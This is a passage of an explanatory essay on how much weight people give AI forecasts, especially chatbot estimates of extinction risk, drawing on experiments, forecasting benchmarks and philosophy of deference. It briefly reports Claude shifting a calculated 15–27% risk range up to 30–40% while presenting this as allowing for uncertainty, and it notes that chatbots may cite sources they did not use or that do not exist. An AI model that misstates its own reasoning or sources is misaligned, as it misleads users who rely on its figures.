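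This looks like the reverse of what Logg and colleagues found among national security professionals. But Abeliuk and colleagues defined skill by past accuracy, whereas the professionals counted as experts because of their jobs. Someone can work in a field for decades without learning how good their forecasts are. If that explains the difference, AI researchers could respond to a machine's estimate of AI risk as the professionals did, since they know their subject well but have no feedback on their long-range forecasts.

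All the volunteers gave more weight to a machine forecast that agreed with what they already believed. The effect was nearly twice as large among the less accurate half of them. A reader who thinks AI is harmless might similarly accept one chatbot's risk estimate of 0.1% and dismiss another's estimate of 10% as machine error.

### Chatbots as forecasting assistants

Unlike a trend line, a chatbot can explain its forecast and answer objections. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people a chatbot to consult while they answered six questions about the following weeks (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). The questions included how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, how many AI papers researchers would post on a large repository that month, and how much computing power the Bitcoin network would have at the end of the year.

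Two of the three groups used GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. In one, the model was told to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates, or how often similar things had happened before. In the other, it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third group used an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast. The table shows each group's average error, in units of the spread of errors in the third group.

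| | Weak chatbot without forecasts | "Superforecaster" chatbot | Deliberately biased chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Both versions of GPT-4-Turbo cut the error by about a quarter, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the "superforecaster" cut the error by clearly more than the other version. But Schoenegger and colleagues made that comparison after seeing how much the question affected the results, so it is weaker evidence than the first row.

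When the researchers asked the two assistants directly for Bitcoin forecasts, the good one's answer was 49% too low and the biased one's was 57% too high, which may explain the Bitcoin result. If most people's own guesses were too low, the biased assistant's advice would have pulled them in the right direction, while the good one's would have done little for them.

That doesn't explain why the biased assistant helped on other questions. Its direct forecast of the number of migrants was almost six times the true figure, yet people who used it did slightly better on that question than the group with the weak chatbot. Participants could type any number, and before the researchers trimmed the answers, some were so extreme that group averages differed by up to a factor of a thousand. A forecast six times too high is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have been a hundred times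 too high. On the dollar-rouble exchange rate, where wild guesses are less likely, people with the biased assistant did worse than those with the weak chatbot.

A chatbot can give this sort of help only if its estimate is roughly the right order of magnitude. People disagree about the order of magnitude of the risk of extinction from AI, so a biased assistant could easily move a user further from the truth without anyone finding out.

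The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people do with an assistant than without one. It also doesn't show how far participants followed the assistants, because they gave no estimates beforehand. They may have copied the assistant's number, or they may have reasoned better after discussing base rates with it.

### Investors and AI forecasts

In an August 2024 experiment, people responded less to a forecast when they were told AI was involved in making it. The researchers asked 1,800 Americans with investment experience to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next 12 months. The average answer was 8.3%. Everyone then read the same forecast of 5%, which the researchers attributed to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to analysts there using AI tools, or to an advanced AI model, and made a second prediction.

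The researchers estimated how much more people moved for each extra point between their first prediction and the advised 5%. They did not calculate a weight for each person because that would mean dividing by tiny gaps when someone started close to the advice. On average, people closed about half the gap. They closed significantly less of it when the analysts had used AI, and they rated both forecasts involving AI as less credible than the analysts' own.

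This fits the pattern in Önkal's experiment, since the human alternative was again an expert. The bank's reputation can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts who used AI worked for Goldman Sachs too. Oddly, though, the main result on return predictions concerns these analysts and not the AI on its own. If people simply distrusted AI, they should have discounted forecasts from the AI alone at least as much. Perhaps some participants thought that analysts who use AI are cutting corners, but the experiment can't confirm this.

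The researchers then ran two follow-up experiments with 600 new people each. In one, they replaced the unnamed AI with ChatGPT, but this didn't make people more responsive to the forecast. In the other, people read the forecast without a source, made their second prediction, and only then learned where the forecast came from. Learning that AI was involved lowered their ratings of the forecast's credibility. This drop is hard to attribute to anything but the source, because everyone had already read and used the number.

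People who scored higher on a short quiz about AI moved further towards the forecast from analysts using AI. People who know more about AI also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that AI education could build trust. In any case, the aim should be for people to give a forecast the weight it deserves, rather than to trust it more.

### Stated preferences and actual use

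Surveys of whether people prefer human or machine forecasts may be a poor guide to how people use them. Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice didn't predict whether or how they used it. There was a similar mismatch in the investment experiment, where women rated AI's trustworthiness relative to Goldman Sachs at 3.8 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, but moved more readily than men towards the AI's forecast.

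Fu and Hanaki asked their students whether AI or humans would judge the articles more accurately, and the students relied more on advice from the source they had named. Their answers may have predicted behaviour better than a general preference did because the question was about accuracy at one specific task. Someone can dislike taking advice from machines and still think a particular machine is probably right. Researchers surveying people about AI risk would therefore do better to ask which source is more likely to be accurate about extinction than to ask which one people like or trust.

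Fu and Hanaki also analyzed whether students changed their first answers separately from how much they changed them. When advice was further from a student's first answer, the student was more likely to change the answer but moved a smaller share of the distance toward the advice. A label could affect either decision. If naming a chatbot as the source makes more people ignore an estimate entirely, explaining the estimate better won't help much.

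People may also follow a machine more when they keep some control over the result. Fu and Hanaki cite a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice when they could make small adjustments to it. They also cite work by Tse and colleagues in which people given more freedom over the final decision relied too much even on algorithms that performed poorly. Letting users adjust a forecast may therefore increase their reliance on it whether or not the forecast is good.

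### Overriding a better machine

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Of these participants, 493 also saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The AI was built to estimate ages and was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants learned that it was better than the average person but not as good as the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated.

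People without the AI classified 65.5% of the faces correctly. Seeing the AI's probabilities raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, but 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by copying them every time. They repeated the AI's number almost exactly in only 6% of cases.

Caplin and colleagues attribute part of this to overconfidence. About 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and on average confidence was 10.6 points higher than accuracy. Someone who mistakenly believes they are among the best judges of age has a good reason to override an AI that is only better than average.

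Among people of equal ability, those whose view of their own performance was one standard deviation more accurate gained 1.4 points more from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people lost out mainly by overriding the AI on photographs it got right, and less confident people lost out mainly by following it on photographs it got wrong.

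The participants never found out whether their answers were correct, so they could not learn that they were worse than the AI. Showing them the correct answers for a few hundred photographs would have removed much of their overconfidence. People who judge extinction risk don't find out whether they are right either, and their mistakes may be harder to correct because there is no comparable set of answers to show them.

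### Telling over-reliance from under-reliance

People over-rely on a machine when they give its advice more weight than would have minimised their error, and under-rely on it when they give it less. A researcher can't tell which happened from the weight on advice alone, and needs people's first estimates, the advice, their final estimates and the actual outcomes.

Suppose that on each of 100 questions a person first says 20%, the machine says 60%, and the person settles on 40%, giving the machine's forecast a weight of 0.5. The table shows what the average squared error would have been at other weights, depending on how many of the 100 events happened.

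| Final forecast | Weight on the machine | Error if 50 events happened | Error if 30 events happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.29 | **0.21** |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

If 50 events happened, the best weight was 0.75, so the person under-relied on the machine. If 30 happened, the best weight was 0.25, so the same behaviour was over-reliance. In real data the estimates vary from question to question, so the researcher tries each possible weight on all of them and picks the one with the smallest average error.

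In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to advice with the theoretically best weight. Some received one randomly chosen person's estimate, and the rest received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. A stranger's guess is on average as good as one's own, so its best weight is about 0.5. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess that its best weight is nearly 1. People gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation, as in the other experiments, by relying more on the algorithm than on the stranger. But they also under-relied on the algorithm by more, falling 0.66 short of its best weight compared with 0.26 for the stranger.

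The students in Osaka came closer to the best weight. Those who received ChatGPT's advice started with an accuracy of 70.3, and the advice scored 72.1. If the two sets of errors were largely independent, the best weight for the advice would have been a little above one half, and the students gave it 0.59. Those who received a fellow student's advice should also have given it about half, but they gave it 0.33. Final accuracy was only slightly higher with ChatGPT's advice (73.4) than with a student's (72.7), because errors change little when the weight is slightly off. In the invented example too, a weight that misses the best one by 0.25 makes the result only 0.01 worse.

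People can also be right to give machine forecasts little weight. Most volunteers on the platform that Abeliuk and colleagues studied nearly ignored the machine forecasts, but this was not necessarily aversion, because the models were only about as accurate as the people. When the researchers simulated greater reliance on the models, forecasts improved on questions where the models were good and got worse where they were poor, and the losses were somewhat larger than the gains. They concluded that it was sensible for people to rely heavily on their own views unless they had strong reasons to expect the model to do better.

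Averaging across questions can hide both under-reliance and over-reliance on a machine. Suppose the best weight to give a machine's forecasts is 1 on economic questions and 0 on political ones, and a user gives them 0.5 on everything. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the user's average weight may match the average best weight, even though the user relied on the machine too little in economics and too much in politics. Researchers should therefore compare the user's weight with the best weight separately for each kind of question.

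It is better to divide the cases by topic or by the machine's stated confidence, which users know before deciding, than by whether the machine turned out to be right, as Caplin and colleagues did with their photographs. Counting every wrong answer that people followed as over-reliance is unfair to them, because they couldn't know which answers would be wrong. When a perfectly calibrated machine gives events a 70% chance, they will fail to happen three times in ten, and following the machine was still the best policy.

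How much weight people should give a machine's estimate also depends on the machine. GPT-4-Turbo and the age-estimation model are both old by now, and users who learned how much to rely on a weaker system will rely too little on a better one if they keep their habits. Measurements of how much people rely on AI also go out of date as systems improve.

If a chatbot puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a researcher can measure how far people move their own estimates towards that figure, but has no outcomes to use in working out how far they should have moved.

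## Deciding how much weight a machine forecast deserves

Even without such outcomes, a listener can choose a sensible weight for a machine's estimate of extinction risk. Before choosing that weight, the listener can look up how accurate the machine has been on questions with known answers, judge whether that accuracy carries over to extinction, and check whether the machine gives the same answer when asked again.

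### Check the record

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a meteorologist gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 10 of them. Each dry day scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and each wet day scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.13, and saying 0% would have scored 0.10. Someone who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by saying 50%.

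Mistakes about rare events barely affect the Brier score. If a type of event happens one time in 100, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099, and one who always says 10% scores 0.0180. The second forecast is ten times too high, but its score is only 0.0081 worse. If such events make up a tenth of a tournament's questions, the overall score worsens by about 0.0008, which would be very hard to detect. A system can therefore match the best humans in a tournament and still overestimate the probability of rare disasters tenfold.

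The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, its leaderboard converts Brier scores to a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

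By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the accuracy gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%.

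Half of the benchmark consists of "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The other half consists of "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. Market questions often concern one-off events, so they are more like questions about AI risk. In July Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

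However, a system that can search the web could score well on market questions by copying the running price or crowd forecast that the platforms publish. For extinction, the nearest thing it could copy is a survey of experts, and nobody knows how accurate such surveys are.

The human results in the comparison are also old. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and AI systems now face different ones, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with humans as they performed in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also says its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

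*The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's published data, found that the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved market questions as much weight as their 521 dataset questions. Using data published in August, it also calculates their Brier score on market questions as about 0.060. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the same score at roughly 0.039 in April, and the superforecasters had made no new forecasts in the meantime. Perhaps more of their old questions had resolved, or the adjustment had shifted everyone's scores, but it isn't safe to compare figures from different months.

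A respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that, with so many AI systems entering, one could also beat the superforecasters by luck. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. By April, three of them had fallen below. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck, although these scores covered only dataset questions.

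Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which AI forecasting programs ("bots") and ten of the platform's top human forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the ten best bots into a team and scores that team against the Pros. A negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
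| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead over the bots in the summer was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap, so either side could have been slightly better. For comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models released a year and a half apart, differ by about 16 points on a similar Metaculus measure. The best individual Pros still seem to be ahead, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

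A team's score also depends on which bots are in it. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging in many weak forecasters can lose the advantage of the strong ones.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) warns that recent cup results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, so the warning is against the author's interest.

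The Hindustan Times also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because newspapers rarely report on developers who lose money on these markets.

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. Most people are much worse. In October 2025 the median member of the public already ranked 22nd on ForecastBench, behind superforecasters and several language models. On these short-term questions, most people should give a leading AI forecaster far more weight than their own guess.

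However, this track record comes from particular forecasting systems. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model check their reasoning. An ordinary chatbot may do much less when someone types in a question. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing one system's search tool made its Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times as high. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones.

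A track record should also come from forecasts made before anyone knew the answers. Developers often test a system on past events, but the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may find an article written afterwards. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In one study, the Brier scores of models told to ignore a known outcome differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know it. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters inconclusive, largely because they relied on past events. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by asking about future events.

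### Ask whether the record transfers

Metaculus reports that its spring tournament had 297 scored questions, all of which resolved between January and May 2026. An estimate of extinction risk by 2100 covers a period about 200 times as long, and it can't be scored in time to be useful.

AI systems already produce long-range forecasts that look just like their short-range ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, such as the 200 or more viruses that cause colds. But nobody can score that forecast until 2040. The system's success with questions about next month makes its 7% more credible only if short-range and long-range questions take similar skills.

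Skill in forecasting tournaments may not carry over to estimates of extinction risk from AI. Tournament winners often start from base rates and then adjust, but human extinction has no base rate. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners.

Another winning technique, capping a bot's predictions to keep them away from 0% and 100%, would directly distort an extinction estimate. In the same survey, 38% of winners did this, and they tended to score higher than the winners who didn't. A cap protects a bot from the huge penalty for being certain and wrong. But a bot with a 2% minimum will output 2% even when its research supports an estimate of 0.1%.

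Many AI risk estimates also depend on a condition, such as rapid AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems had improved since but were still worse than top superforecasters. A reader who asks for the risk "if nobody regulates AI" should trust the answer less than the system's general record suggests.

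AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts don't see these misses as a particular failing, because events with a 5% chance do happen, and one burst of fast progress could cause many related misses. Others think that base rates fail in a field that changes this quickly, and that arguments from first principles work better.

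Telling a forecasting AI to assume fast progress apparently doesn't fix this. The experts said the AI just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Does short-run accuracy say who is right about extinction?

Researchers could test this on people using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On the whole, the best near-term forecasters were about as worried about long-run risks as the other participants.

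The test may have missed a modest relationship. The tournament had 169 participants, so the margin of error on each correlation was at least ±0.15. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. The participants were also similar in accuracy, with just 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Still, the result undermines the argument that the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk must be better because they are better forecasters, since they and the experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions.

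The experts did better on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
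| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The same fast progress caused all four surprises, so they aren't independent results. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but a ratio between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 is more reasonable.

The climate questions are a reason to discount even that. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have expected technology to advance quickly in every field and been right about AI because it did advance quickly there.

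The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Even this question is about how capable AI becomes, not whether it kills anyone.

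People can make some use of an AI forecaster's track record by splitting a question about AI risk into parts. Its forecasts may deserve a lot of weight on whether a law passes this year, somewhat less on what AI systems will be able to do by 2028, and little on whether a superintelligent system would wipe out humanity. If the forecaster gives only one overall number, it isn't clear how much of that number depends on the kinds of forecasts anyone has tested.

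### Ask the same question again

*Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk* describes a March 2024 exchange in which Claude Sonnet, a chatbot made by Anthropic, put the chance that a future superintelligence would harm humanity at 30–50%. The writer took this as real evidence, arguing that language models can solve unfamiliar logic problems and usually give reasonable probabilities. But when the writer tried the same exchange in a new session, Claude wouldn't give a number.

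The published exchange was part of a longer conversation, which may have influenced the answer. The question set no time frame and asked about "harm", while the answer was about existential risk and severe harm. Claude based its figure partly on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. So the 30–50% figure records one model's answer in one conversation and doesn't measure the risk.

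Claude Opus, a larger model of the same period, gave 30–40% in reply to a similar question and showed its working. It multiplied a 70% chance that people build superintelligence, a 60% chance that its goals are misaligned, a 50% chance that safety measures fail and a 70% chance that it can overpower humanity:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.147, or about 15%.

More pessimistic values for the last two factors gave about 27%. Claude then "expanded" 15–27% to 30–40% to allow for uncertainty. Uncertainty justifies widening a range in both directions, but this change moved the whole range above the calculated values. The user who posted the answer on a forum nevertheless found it valuable, partly because it came from an AI.

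Polls of newer models also show how much a forecast depends on the question. Opper's *What is your p(doom)* asked five models for the probability that superintelligent AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity* had six models debate a narrower question. Four models took part in both.

| Model | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI "ends humanity" |
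|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26–50% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26–50% | 10%, changed from 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1–10% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1–10% | 10% |

These answers could be consistent. A model could give 10% to extinction and another 20% to a future in which humans survive without power. In the debate, Claude stressed that extinction is a much narrower outcome than catastrophe. But the polls also differed in other ways. The second offered 10% and 25% but nothing in between, and the models saw each other's arguments, which changed Kimi's vote. Either difference could have affected the answers, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the definition.

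Several models cited AI Impacts' surveys of researchers in support of 10%. Someone who has already moved their estimate towards the researchers' median, and then moves it again because the models gave 10%, counts the surveys twice. The summary of the debate is also unreliable, because it lists all the models as agreeing on 10% although GLM 5 had stayed at 25%.

Kauk's study of 241 language models is the most systematic so far, and a much better guide than a forum post to what language models typically produce. But a median over many models doesn't measure how much one chatbot's answer would change in another session or with different wording, which someone who has consulted a single chatbot also needs to know.

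Fortunately, this is easy to test at home:

- Ask the identical question in several new sessions, without giving your own opinion.
- Ask for the chance that humanity survives as well as the chance that it doesn't. The two should add up to 100%. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found that twelve older models gave "yes" an average probability well above 50%, although the answers to the questions split almost evenly between yes and no.
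- Ask about 2050 and about 2100. The earlier date can't have the higher probability.
- Ask first for any number, then with a list of options, and see whether the list changes the answer.

Suppose the same question gets answers of 3%, 10% and 30%. In log-odds these are −3.48, −2.20 and −0.85, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a single answer has a typical random error of at least that size. Averaging many answers would reduce this error, but not a mistake that all the answers share. A chatbot that gives exactly 10% every time could still be wrong.

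### Replace your own view or add to it?

The extreme case is full deference. Philosophers call a source an expert function for you if, on learning that it gives a claim the probability x, you would give the claim the probability x too:

P(claim | the source's probability is x) = x, for every x.

The idea of an expert function goes back to work by Haim Gaifman in 1988. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every x, meaning every probability the forecaster might give. Someone who accepts a chatbot's 10% but would suspect a malfunction if it gave 60% isn't treating it as an expert function, because they are using their own opinion to decide which answers to accept.

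In 2007, Adam Elga distinguished such an expert from a "guru", who knows more than you in general but may lack something you know. In his view, you should adopt the opinion the guru would hold after learning your extra information. For example, a chatbot trained before July 2026 may have no information about the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who otherwise trusts the chatbot should tell it about the incident and use its revised estimate.

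Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that when you have good grounds to think someone is more likely than you to be right, their belief should replace your own reasons about the matter rather than be added to them. If you keep weighing your own reasons, you will sometimes overrule a better judge. Most of Caplin and colleagues' participants made this mistake, since they would have judged ages more accurately by copying the AI every time.

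Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority goes badly wrong. If a trusted leader tells followers something monstrous, they have no grounds for rejecting it. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose opinions add to our evidence. Defenders of Zagzebski reply that the followers still have their reasons for trusting the leader, and that an outrageous claim can undermine those reasons. But the followers need some opinion of their own on the subject to recognise the claim as outrageous, so the reply seems to concede part of Lackey's point.

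For probabilities, the dispute partly comes down to whether the listener's own estimate contains any information that the machine's doesn't.

### Calculate the weight

Call the typical size of the listener's error s1 and the machine's s2, and suppose that neither is systematically too high or too low. The correlation between the two errors is r. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the listener gives the machine a weight of w, the combined estimate has an average squared error of

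(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

If the listener's errors are typically twice the machine's (s1 = 2, s2 = 1) and unrelated to them, the best weight on the machine is 4/5 = 0.8. The listener's own estimate still helps because its errors sometimes cancel the machine's. The typical error of the combination is about 0.89, compared with 1 for the machine alone, so a listener who deferred fully to the machine would lose little accuracy.

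If the correlation r is 0.5, the best weight is 3/3 = 1. The listener's estimate is then the machine's plus extra noise, so it adds nothing. Zagzebski's advice is correct in this case, and Lackey's is better when the listener has information that the machine lacks. Above 0.5, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, so the listener should move past the machine's number, away from their own, though few people know r well enough to try this.

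The opposite case matters more for chatbots. If the listener's and the chatbot's estimates come from the same surveys, and the chatbot's differs only by added random noise, the best weight to give the chatbot's estimate is 0, however confident it sounds.

A researcher can estimate s1, s2 and r from past forecasts on short-run questions, but has to guess them for extinction. "Error" here means the distance in log-odds from the estimate that someone with all the available evidence would reach. The table uses a listener who starts at 2%, hears 10% from a machine and has a typical error of 2, so it wouldn't be surprising if someone with all the evidence reached an estimate anywhere from 0.3% to 13%.

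| Machine's typical error | Best weight if r = 0 | New estimate | Best weight if r = 0.5 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 7.3% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1.3 | 0.70 | 6.3% | 0.87 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.3% | 0.14 | 2.5% |

The second row applies if the chatbot's only fault is random variation between its answers, as in the invented stability test. That is too generous, because the chatbot may also be repeating other people's mistakes. The spread of expert opinion gives some idea of how large those mistakes could be. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the quartiles were 1% and 25%, which correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log-odds. Taking the median of many researchers' estimates cancels some of their individual errors, but not the errors they share.

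When a chatbot gives only a figure of 10%, the last row therefore seems closest, and the listener should end up at about 3%. A listener who had already taken the surveys into account should stay nearer to 2%.

It is better to combine your forecast with a chatbot's yourself than to ask the chatbot to take your view into account. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own. The models became 17–28% more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Current models may revise more sensibly. Even so, someone who writes down an estimate before asking the machine, doesn't mention it, and then combines the two knows how much weight each one got.

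## Checking for shared errors when many people rely on the same few models

A survey, an executive and a chatbot may all put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% because the executive read the survey and the chatbot's training data included both estimates. A listener who treats them as three independent sources counts the same evidence three times.

### One survey heard three times

A likelihood ratio of 3 for the survey raises a listener's estimate from 2% to about 5.8%, as the professor's alarm did. If the listener then multiplies the odds by 3 for the executive and by 3 again for the chatbot, they reach odds of 27 to 49, or a probability of about 35.5%.

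It is a mistake to reuse the survey's likelihood ratio for the executive's quotation. The executive's ratio should measure how much more likely the executive is to quote the published survey if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. If the executive is equally likely to quote it either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 5.8%. If inside knowledge makes the quotation slightly more likely when the danger is real, say 60% against 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and the listener should move to about 6.8%.

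People may not be quite as naive as the listener who reaches 35.5%. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people made forecasts with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or both. When they had only one adviser, they gave the company's AI a weight of 0.65 and the personal AI a weight of 0.55. On the averaging model, this means they treated the company's AI as about 1.9 times as precise as themselves and the personal AI as about 1.2 times as precise. If they had thought the advisers were independent, they should have given their own forecast a weight of about 0.25 when they saw both, but they gave it 0.35.

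That could mean they allowed for some overlap, or that people like to give their own view about a third of the weight however many advisers they have. The estimates are also rough, with the interval around 0.65 running from 0.42 to 0.79. And two AI advisers side by side look alike, unlike a survey, an executive and a chatbot.

### Tracing a figure to its origin

A listener can often find a common origin with a few checks:

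- Write down the harm, the deadline and any condition attached to each figure. Statements that share an unusual definition probably share a source.
- Follow the citations back to whoever asked the question or worked out the estimate, and count those people rather than the articles about them.
- Compare dates. A chatbot that finished training before September 2026 and can't search the web didn't get its 10% from AI Impacts' latest survey, which wasn't out yet, though it may have got it from an older one.
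- Look for copied mistakes. If an executive and a chatbot both give the survey's 10% as the chance that AI "kills everyone", leaving out the outcomes that people survive, they probably picked up the same misquotation.

It is worth asking a chatbot where its number came from, but it may name a survey that it didn't use or that doesn't exist, so the listener has to look the survey up. When there is no citation to follow, it helps to ask whether the executive would be quoting 1% if the survey's result had been 1%. If so, the executive's figure adds no evidence beyond the survey's.

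### How often models make the same mistake

Asking chatbots from several companies protects against shared errors only to the extent that the chatbots make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that the best models' remaining errors overlap the most.

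Some of this agreement comes from problems with the test rather than the models. A badly worded question can lead both models and human students to the same wrong answer, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test.

Polling many models can be less accurate than asking one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which model that was.

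Probability forecasts are closer to AI risk estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.77 across pairs of models. Dropping the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

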